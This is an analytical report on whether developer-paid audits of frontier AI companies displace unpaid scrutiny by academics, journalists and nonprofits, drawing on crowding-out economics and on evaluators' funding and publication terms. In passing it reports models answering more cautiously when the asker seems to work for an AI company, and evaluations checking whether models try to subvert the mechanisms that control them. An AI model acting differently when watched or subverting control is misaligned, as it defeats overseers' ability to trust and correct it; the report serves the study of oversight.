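# Paid audits and unpaid scrutiny of AI developers: displacement, net reduction or addition

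## Who examines AI developers, and who pays them?

AI developers are the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which describe each model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outsiders also examine these companies. University researchers test the models, journalists report on the companies' behaviour, civil-society groups press for information, and specialist organisations measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. Occasionally an employee discloses something the company would have kept quiet.

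In the autumn of 2026, AI developers began to bring outside examiners into their offices, and six companies promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Paid auditors could replace people who already examine these companies without developer funding, leaving the total amount of scrutiny unchanged. They could also reduce the total by driving away more scrutiny than they provide, or increase it by adding to the existing work.

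The size of any such effect depends on how many examiners developers pay, which is fewer than talk of "hiring auditors" suggests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same outside organisations worked with several developers, and in some cases a developer helped to fund the organisation that evaluated it. The count covers only disclosed funding and tests that developers chose to cite, so it omits work such as hostile academic papers and newspaper investigations.

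### Audits, evaluations and disclosures

An audit checks an organisation against criteria set beforehand and ends in an opinion on whether it meets them. In a SOC 2 examination, a routine type of audit, an accounting or assurance firm compares a company's security controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and reports where they fall short.

An evaluation measures what a system does and does not have to set a pass mark. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an evaluation from August 2026. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave AI models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company.

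In a whistleblower's disclosure, someone with inside knowledge reports danger or wrongdoing, usually against the employer's wishes. In July 2024, for example, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about agreements that allegedly kept staff from warning regulators.

Much of what people now call AI auditing is evaluation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also finds that outside assessment today mostly tests the capabilities of models, at the few developers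 that volunteer. It proposes a full audit that would cover the whole organisation, including its security and governance.

Payment matters more than method in determining who displaces whom, so this report defines paid and unpaid work by whether the developer pays for it. A "paid audit" is any outside examination of a developer or its systems for which the developer pays the examiner, including examinations that an accountant would not call audits. "Unpaid scrutiny" is examination by people the developer does not pay for that work, though a university or foundation may well pay their salaries. An "evaluator" is any organisation that tests AI systems or safety practices, whoever pays. "Access" is what an examiner may see or use, from the public product to a model's internals, company documents and staff. An "embedded evaluator" works inside the developer with some of the access that employees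 have.

### Five kinds of payer

Developers pay some examiners directly, chiefly consulting and assurance firms. Philanthropy funds most of the specialist nonprofits. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, one such research group, says it relies on donations to stay independent. Governments fund their own institutes and sometimes private evaluators. Universities pay academics, and newsrooms pay reporters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) counts the Stanford group behind HELM, a public set of model tests, among the main providers of evaluation. Most whistleblowers are unpaid, and so are the people who probe public models in their spare time.

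Many organisations draw on several of these sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies, including Google, and built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. It is therefore better to ask who paid for a particular piece of work than to label the whole organisation "paid" or "unpaid". A Google contract does not turn an Epoch study of another developer into a paid audit, though it may give Epoch a reason to stay on good terms with Google.

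Free access is harder to classify. Developers often give evaluators free tokens, the units of text by which they bill for the use of a model. Tokens used to test the developer's own model only cover a cost of the examination, but tokens that an evaluator uses for its own programming are a subsidy, because they replace a bill it would otherwise have paid. Neither is a fee, but the subsidy is a financial benefit that the evaluator could lose.

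### The evaluators and their money

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. It relies on donations from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences and from the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The rule on employees used to be looser, and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding.

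METR also does not charge companies for its risk assessments, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* rules out compensation for any of this work. Companies do provide access and a "significant" quantity of free tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. By the test above, some of that is subsidy. METR labels most of its model evaluations as partnerships with the developer, but it labels its tests of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. METR did not need the cooperation of DeepSeek's and Qwen's developers because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

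Apollo Research has moved from philanthropic towards commercial funding. It specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for its general support. Apollo Research also built tests for deception under contract for the UK institute and advised an AI company on one section of its safety policy. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that market demand for its evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. Venture investors paid for a product arm that builds monitoring software for AI agents, while philanthropy continues to support the governance work and some of the research. The announcement names no AI developer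 among the investors and gives no figure for fees from developers. The software is intended first for companies at the frontier of agent development, so Apollo may sell products to the companies it evaluates.

Transluce is closer to METR. It is a nonprofit that raises donations, and it says that both developers and governments use its tools. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually explicit terms: neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation, including conditions on model access, contingent pay and when an evaluator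 should step aside.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools for examining what happens inside a model, is the assessor that least resembles an outside auditor. Its announcement of a $50 million funding round in April 2025 listed Anthropic as an investor, so a competitor of OpenAI has held a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If OpenAI pays for the work, it meets the definition of a paid audit only loosely, because the findings are mainly for the company being examined.

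Accenture, the consulting firm, is the clearest case of a paid evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, describes an agreement for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money, neither of which exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That sum is for building capacity in the field and is not an audit fee, but even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, it would come to some $200 million a year, against Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. Accenture's position as a customer may matter more. It is Anthropic's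 largest deployment of Claude Code, a programming tool, so the evaluator's own business runs partly on the product of the company it evaluates. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be neither financially nor operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. The money looks too small to make Accenture financially dependent on Anthropic, but whether Accenture is operationally dependent is harder to judge from outside.

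Other firms already sell similar services. Schellman offers accredited AI assurance, and the contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician whom Krywko interviewed, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Most of this work probably concerns companies that use AI or build products on it. Only work on the developers themselves can compete directly with the academics and reporters who study them.

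The UK AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. Developers give it early access to their models but do not fund it. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the UK institute and its American counterpart among the outside bodies that had tested its models, and said that assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. The UK institute also provides funding, as METR's and Apollo's accounts both show.

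METR and Transluce, the two nonprofits most prominent in the new arrangements, take no fee from the developers they examine, so their work counts as unpaid scrutiny. They are not independent in every respect, however. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) adds that a lead outside investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to a researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though a spokesperson said this happened after the investigation had ended. The objection is fair, but it concerns personal ties and access rather than fees. Putting METR and Accenture in one category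 would make it hard to tell whether fees or privileged access changed the behaviour of other examiners.

### Agreements and duties as of December 2026

OpenAI has supported outside testing of its unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But most such evaluations gave evaluators no access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to change this and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, although a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

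| Arrangement | Key date | Voluntary? | Who chooses the examiner? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | 18 September 2026 | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic and METR | 15 October 2026 | Yes | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| OpenAI and four assessors | 16 November 2026 | Yes | OpenAI | Donors for METR and Transluce; less clear for Apollo and Goodfire |
| White House accord | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Each company | Each company, if it hires a firm for a fee |
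| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | No | The developer | The developer |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) put the pledge into effect with METR. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that Anthropic has no veto over their reports. Anthropic can, however, require some redactions. One early report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), studied how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks, and was in early talks with the AI platform Hugging Face.

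OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. The programme that followed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Each assessor has a set task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control.
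- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, has preliminary agreement.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It sees a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. The two sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.
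- Goodfire analyses model internals during training.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was already complaining by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

The White House accord covers more companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as signatories. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them at the launch on 29 September. The accord set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies accepted in early December. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and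 announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and none sets a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves qualifications, independence and conflicts of interest open, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real and affects how many paid audits the accord will produce. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its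 commitments under the accord. A company could perhaps satisfy the White House by using an unpaid nonprofit, in which case it would meet the deadline without paying any new fees. However, there is also some pressure to use paid assessors. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies, and that businesses that already sell evaluations are among the alternatives.

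The EU's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice offers them one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions such as when a search finds no suitable evaluator. The developer appoints the evaluator, who tests the model but does not audit the company.

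Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such audit requirement in any US state and says the first audits will take place in 2028. A developer that retains its auditor chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. From 2028, large frontier developers will therefore have to buy an audit every year, whether or not they still welcome unpaid evaluators.

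## What is the difference between displacement, net reduction and addition?

The three outcomes differ in how much unpaid scrutiny disappears for each unit of paid auditing that arrives. Let P be the amount of paid auditing and U the amount of unpaid scrutiny, both in the same unit. If audits grow by ΔP and this changes unpaid scrutiny by ΔU, the crowd-out rate is

c = −ΔU / ΔP

The minus sign makes c positive when unpaid scrutiny falls. Total scrutiny, P + U, changes by (1 − c) × ΔP. If c is 1, outsiders drop as much work as auditors take on, so the total does not change, which is displacement. If c is above 1, the total falls even though audits have grown, which is net reduction. If c is below 1, the total rises, which is addition. Between 0 and 1, outsiders do less than they would have done, but the audits more than make up the loss. At 0, outsiders do the same amount as before, and below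 0 they do more, which is crowding in.

ΔU is the difference between what outsiders did and the counterfactual, which is what they would have done if audits had not grown. A comparison with last year can give a very different answer. Suppose outsiders reported 40 problems both last year and this year, while audits added 20. If growing public interest in AI would otherwise have led outsiders to report 50 this year, ΔU is −10 and the crowd-out rate c is 0.5, whereas the comparison with last year gives a rate of zero. That comparison can also overstate crowd-out, for example when a foundation ends a grant programme for its own reasons and an analyst blames the audits. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate c, for instance by comparing developers that buy audits with similar ones that do not.

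### A worked example

Suppose outsiders would report 40 problems a year without audits, and paid audits then find 20. The table gives four ways outsiders might respond. Its last column assumes that outsiders publish everything they find and auditors publish half.

| Outcome | Outsiders' findings | Auditors' findings | c | Total findings | Public findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 40 | 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
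| Crowding in | 46 | 20 | −0.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Partial crowding out | 35 | 20 | 0.25 | 55 | 45 |
| Displacement | 20 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Net reduction | 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 20 |

In the displacement row the total is still 40, but the public learns of only 30 problems. The audits added 10 public findings and displaced 20, so the crowd-out rate in public findings is 2, and what counts as displacement in total findings is a net reduction in public ones. If auditors publish a share s of what they find and outsiders publish everything, public findings fall whenever c, the crowd-out rate in total findings, is greater than s. With s at one half, a crowd-out rate of 0.6 would raise total findings from 40 to 48 and lower public findings from 40 to 38. A developer could then correctly say that scrutiny had increased, even though the public knew less.

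The figure of one half is invented. Whether work is paid is also a poor guide to whether it is public. For example, Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence in METR's unpaid assessment secret. A paid auditor with a strong right to publish could tell the public more than an unpaid evaluator with a weak one.

A small value of c can also result from large changes in opposite directions among outsiders. If academics go from 20 findings to 10 while journalists go from 20 to 25, unpaid scrutiny falls by only 5 and c is 0.25, as in the mildest crowding-out row above. But academics now produce half as many findings, and newspaper reporting is unlikely to replace technical tests of a model.

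### Which unit to count in

Hours of work are an obvious unit, though outsiders who probe chatbots in their spare time seldom record their hours. The larger difficulty is that an hour with a developer's internal documents is worth more than an hour with the public product, or at least something different. Suppose auditors find one problem every 10 hours and outsiders find one every 40. If audits add 1,000 hours and outsiders cut 1,000, the crowd-out rate in hours is one. But auditors find 100 more problems and outsiders find 25 fewer, so the rate in findings is 0.25.

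Spending has a similar defect as a measure. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest far more than Open Philanthropy granted to Apollo. If even a modest part of the Accenture money went to audits, total spending on scrutiny would probably rise, whether or not anyone found more problems.

That follows because c has a ceiling in every unit. Audits can't displace more problem reports than outsiders would have made without them. If outsiders would have reported 40 problems and audits add 20, c can't exceed 2. If audits add 50, c can't exceed 0.8, and net reduction is impossible in that unit even if outsiders stop reporting entirely. Net reduction is therefore mostly a risk while paid auditing is small compared with the unpaid work.

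Counting findings comes closer to measuring what people want from scrutiny. But a simple count treats a chatbot that swears and a model that conceals its aims as equally serious, and any way of weighting findings by severity is open to dispute. A simple count also includes the same problem twice when two examiners report it.

Coverage, the share of existing problems that at least one examiner finds, avoids double counting. Suppose 100 problems exist and outsiders alone would find 40 of them. Under displacement, outsiders find 20 and auditors find 20. If the two groups find entirely different problems, coverage stays at 40%. If they find the same 20, it drops to 20%. If each group finds a random 20 of the 100, they will share about four, and coverage will be about 36%. Coverage can also fall in the partial crowding-out row, where outsiders find 35 problems and auditors find 20. If the auditors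 find only problems that outsiders also find, coverage falls from 40% to 35%, even though the count of findings rises to 55.

Overlap probably depends on what auditors do with their access. An auditor who reruns public tests will mostly duplicate outside work, while one who reads internal incident reports will find things outsiders could not have seen. Nobody can compute coverage directly, because nobody knows how many problems exist. Counting public findings, with duplicates removed, seems the best practical compromise, although it misses flaws that an auditor found and the developer quietly repaired. An estimate of c means little unless its unit is stated.

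### The simplest model predicts displacement

Economists have studied crowding out for decades, mostly by asking whether government spending on a good cause leads donors to give less. Their models concern public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. Scrutiny resembles a public good in many respects. If a researcher finds a dangerous flaw and the developer repairs it, every user is safer, including those who did nothing. Someone who cares only that flaws are found therefore has a reason to do less when others do more.

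Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, of income, derived a strong result from this. Each person divides an income yᵢ between private consumption and a contribution gᵢ to a public good, and cares about private consumption and the total G. Prices don't change, so set the price of the public good at one. A contributor stops giving where another dollar of giving is worth just as much to them as another dollar of consumption. For any given G, that condition fixes how much the person spends privately. Call this amount fᵢ(G). Then yᵢ − gᵢ = fᵢ(G) for every contributor, and adding up over everyone gives

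Y − G = Σ fᵢ(G)

where Y is total income. Individual incomes have dropped out. If a dollar moves from one contributor to another, the first gives a dollar less, the second gives a dollar more, and G stays the same, even if the second is by nature far more generous.

The result requires that everyone whose income changes already contributes and that nobody loses more income than they were giving. The proof doesn't carry over directly to several public goods to which everyone contributes. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed that the equilibrium is unique and that small redistributions among contributors leave the total unchanged. Larger ones change who contributes, and therefore the total. Scrutiny of AI developers is arguably several goods, since someone who worries about chatbots' effects on children gets little from an audit of a model's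 hacking skills, so one-for-one replacement is more plausible within a topic than across topics.

The same reasoning applies when a government taxes contributors to supply the good itself. Andreoni (1993) explains in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* that a contributor who pays a dollar in tax toward the public good can get it back by giving a dollar less. Every contributor does so, and the crowd-out rate is exactly one.

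Outside researchers do not pay for a developer's audits, so the analogy needs an adjustment. An audit that costs an outsider nothing is like a gift of free time, since some of the scrutiny the outsider wanted now exists without their effort. They will spend part of that gift on other work and leave part of it as extra scrutiny. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, set out the equations for this case. With N identical outsiders who care only about the total, and who would each put a fraction q of any extra time into scrutiny, the equations reduce to

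c = N(1 − q) / (N(1 − q) + q)

If q is one half, a lone outsider cuts back by half a unit for each unit of auditing. With two outsiders c is 0.67, with ten it is 0.91 and with a hundred it is 0.99. Each outsider offsets part of the increase that the others leave, so with many outsiders almost none of it remains. c approaches one but could exceed it only if q were negative, meaning that an outsider wanted less scrutiny to exist the more freely available it was. Ribar and Wilhelm mention this theoretical possibility in a footnote as "super-crowd-out".

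Economists have found at least one exception within the same family of models. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2014) assume that incomes vary at random and that each person knows only their own. A proportional income tax then makes incomes less variable, and if people give disproportionately more when their incomes are high, average giving falls by more than the tax raises. This effect depends on taxing the contributors, so it has no obvious counterpart when the developer pays for the audit.

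### Why real crowding out is usually smaller

The model's other predictions have not held up well. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if people care only about the total, the share of the population that gives anything falls to zero as the economy grows. *Does Public Policy Crowd Out Private Contributions to Public Goods?* (Nyborg and Rege, 2001) says that the Red Cross looks like a logical inconsistency under that assumption. Bernheim (1986) also concluded that the assumption has untenable implications.

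Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, proposed that people also get a benefit, a "warm glow", from the act of giving. In his formal model, a person's preferences depend on their own contribution both as part of the total and by itself. Someone else's donation adds to the total but gives that person no warm glow, so it is an imperfect substitute for their own and crowding out is incomplete.

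For people who examine AI companies, the glow is often a concrete reward. An academic needs publications, a reporter needs stories, and a hobbyist who breaks a model's safeguards may enjoy the credit. An audit by Accenture gives them none of these. The more such private rewards drive unpaid scrutiny, the closer c should be to zero, unless auditors take those rewards away, for example by finding the publishable result first.

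Andreoni's 1993 experiment tested the one-for-one prediction under conditions chosen to favour it. He put 108 economics students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens a round to keep or to put into a common fund. Given the payoffs, self-interested players would each contribute three. In some groups, each student had to contribute two tokens as a "tax", which should have lowered voluntary contributions to one token each and left the total unchanged. Instead, the total rose by 0.57 tokens per student, so voluntary contributions fell by only 71.5% of the tax. This crowding out reached 84% in the last round before groups changed members, when students had the most practice and the least reason to influence one another. Earlier studies of real donations, which Andreoni reviews, had found rates of 28%, 13% and 5%.

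Ribar and Wilhelm explain the gap by the number of people involved. With more donors, more people can offset any increase, but the larger total also makes each donor care less about adding to it. When there are very many donors, one of these effects usually dominates, and crowding out approaches either zero or one. Their data on 125 international relief charities from 1986 to 1992 suggested it was near zero, since neither government money nor spending by similar charities reduced donations much. The number of people who can seriously test a frontier model lies somewhere between three students and the donors to 125 charities, so neither result applies directly. Based on theory and the charity evidence, partial crowding out is a reasonable starting guess for paid audits, but its size can't be estimated from either.

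### What it takes for total scrutiny to fall

In the simple model, outsiders know what an audit delivers, their own work takes as much effort as before, and they can reduce it by any amount. If any of these three assumptions is wrong, c could rise above one.

The simplest case is one in which outsiders misjudge how much the audits find. Suppose outsiders want 40 problems found and aim to report whatever they expect the auditors to miss. The audits find 20. If outsiders expect the audits to find 20, they report the other 20, and the outcome is displacement. If they expect the audits to find 30, they report 10, and only 30 problems are found in total. The crowd-out rate, c, is then 30 divided by 20, or 1.5. In this version of the model, c is the amount of scrutiny outsiders attribute to an audit divided by the amount it provides. If outsiders expected the audits to find only 5 problems, they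 would report 35, and c would be 0.25.

Nyborg and Rege describe a related model, by Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, of communities that charge a fee to people who skip voluntary work. Participation can drop if people think the fee is enough to hire professionals, but they keep turning up if they think it is only symbolic. Survey answers fitted this pattern. People's beliefs about what the fee buys matter more than the fee itself, and the word "auditor" could lead people to overestimate what auditors do, since the White House accord leaves it undefined. Overestimation should fade as outsiders discover what the auditors missed, but that can only happen if outsiders keep looking or the auditors publish enough for others to judge their work.

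An increase in the time needed for each finding can have the same effect. Suppose outsiders spend 400 days a year on scrutiny and need 10 days for each finding, so they originally report 40. If audits double the time needed to 20 days, perhaps because the developer now reserves its best access for the auditor, the same 400 days yield 20 findings and c is 1. If outsiders also respond to the audits by halving the time they spend on scrutiny, they report 10 findings and c is 1.5. Neither change alone would have reduced the combined total from auditors and outsiders. The loss counts as crowding out only if the audits caused the increase in time per finding. If the developer would have restricted access anyway, the counterfactual should include that restriction.

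A research team or a newspaper's AI desk cannot shrink indefinitely because it has fixed costs, such as staff, computing and perhaps a lawyer, which it must pay before it finds anything. Suppose four teams each report 10 problems a year, and their funders will close any team that reports fewer than 8. If audits add 20 findings, the simple model has each team cut back to 5. All four then close, unpaid scrutiny falls to zero, c is 2 and total findings drop from 40 to 20. But if two teams close first, the other two have a reason to stay at 10 each, which keeps the total at 40 and makes the result plain displacement. Fixed costs therefore produce net reduction mainly when teams quit together, as they might if they all relied on one foundation. The loss could also outlast the audits, because the teams would have to pay their start-up costs again before the 40 findings came back.

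Social norms can collapse in a similar way. In a model by Rege that Nyborg and Rege summarise, people contribute partly for the approval of others who contribute, so approval weakens as contributors drop out. The model has two stable states, one in which nearly everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does. Direct government supply can tip a society from the first to the second. Private provision may then fall "by more than one-to-one" and may stay low after the government withdraws. Unpaid testing of AI models could decline in the same way if researchers do it partly because their colleagues respect the work, although nobody appears to have measured such a norm.

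If coverage is the unit, adding an examiner could also cause a net reduction without false beliefs or higher costs. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to help everyone and each person would rather somebody else volunteered. If reporting a problem costs a quarter of what each examiner gains from having it reported, then in the symmetric equilibrium with two examiners, each stays silent a quarter of the time and the problem goes unreported about 6% of the time. With three examiners, each stays silent half the time and the problem goes unreported 12.5% of the time. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* concludes more generally that a larger group is less likely to produce the good at all. I would not rely on this for audits with a fixed scope, because an auditor whose contract requires a particular test has no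 reason to wait for others. The model fits better where the auditor has a vague remit and nobody outside can tell which problems it has examined. Even so, experiments haven't supported the prediction about larger groups very well.

### When audits lead outsiders to do more

An audit crowds in outside work only if it makes that work more productive or more rewarding. In the worked example, outsiders spend 400 days a year and need 10 days to find each problem. Suppose an auditor publishes its test methods, and this lowers the time needed to 8 days. Outsiders might decide that the audits leave them a little less to do and cut their time to 368 days. They would still report 46 problems, as in the example's crowding-in row, where c is −0.3. But if the audits took 160 days, the crowd-out rate in days would be 32 divided by 160, or 0.2. The same audit would therefore crowd in outside work measured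 by problems reported, but crowd it out measured by days spent.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, worked out when people respond to others' contributions by giving more. In their model, a contribution benefits the giver privately as well as benefiting everybody. The two benefits are complements if the private one becomes more valuable as the public total grows, and if the complementarity is strong enough, a person gives more when others do. Cornes and Sandler (1994), in *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model*, confirmed that this can happen even when people are no better off overall. An academic whose paper gets more attention because an audit has put the developer in the news is in roughly this position. But the audit also leaves the academic less to discover, so the academic will do more scrutiny only if the complementarity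 outweighs this ordinary reason to cut back.

In the warm-glow and social-approval models that Nyborg and Rege compare, direct government supply tends to reduce private contributions, while a subsidy to contributors tends to raise them. Audits can resemble either policy. An audit that gives its verdict only to the developer is direct supply. An audit that releases tools and data, or secures access that others can also use, acts more like a subsidy because it makes further findings easier for outsiders to produce. Two audits with the same fee and the same number of findings could therefore have opposite effects, with one having a positive crowd-out rate (less unpaid scrutiny) and the other a negative rate (more unpaid scrutiny).

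## How could paid audits shrink unpaid scrutiny?

Paid audits reduce unpaid scrutiny only if they change something that outside academics and reporters depend on: access to models, staff and grants, readers' attention, courts' use of their findings, or the range of risks that people think worth studying. The evidence from AI consists mostly of contract terms and individual cases, which show how such changes could happen but do not measure how much unpaid work outsiders have given up.

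### Access and the right to publish

Developers decide who gets access beyond the public product. Once a developer has opened its internal documents to a paid auditor, it has less reason to offer early models or research accounts to anyone else, because it can point to the auditor when people ask who checks its claims. Outsiders without that access may then take longer to reach each finding. Others may accept access on confidential terms, and would probably find more but publish a smaller share of what they find.

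How much evaluators could publish was in dispute in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared revealing trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to a rival. Negotiators had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person, familiar with earlier dealings, said the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual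 property.

The companies' position softened within days. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays that both held out for strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to the work must let it review and approve what they write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

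The table gives the terms that three evaluators have since made public. Apollo's come from its own statements, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Agreement | Does the developer pay a fee? | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic (November reports) | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
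| Transluce and OpenAI | No | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the limits affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
| Apollo and OpenAI | Unclear | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. But it can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's report without redactions.

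These terms allow open disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could describe every redaction that mattered to that conclusion. More was cut from its separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said those cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

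OpenAI's assessors face limits on what they can learn as well as what they can publish. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

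METR and Transluce charge no fee, so their terms are evidence about the effects of privileged access but not much about the effects of payment. Anthropic's remark about new firms is better evidence about payment, because Accenture, which Anthropic pays, appears to be one of them. If Anthropic's right to approve reports applies to Accenture, then Accenture has a weaker right to publish than METR does. Paid audits would then publish a smaller share of their findings than the unpaid work they might replace, and public findings could fall even while total findings rose.

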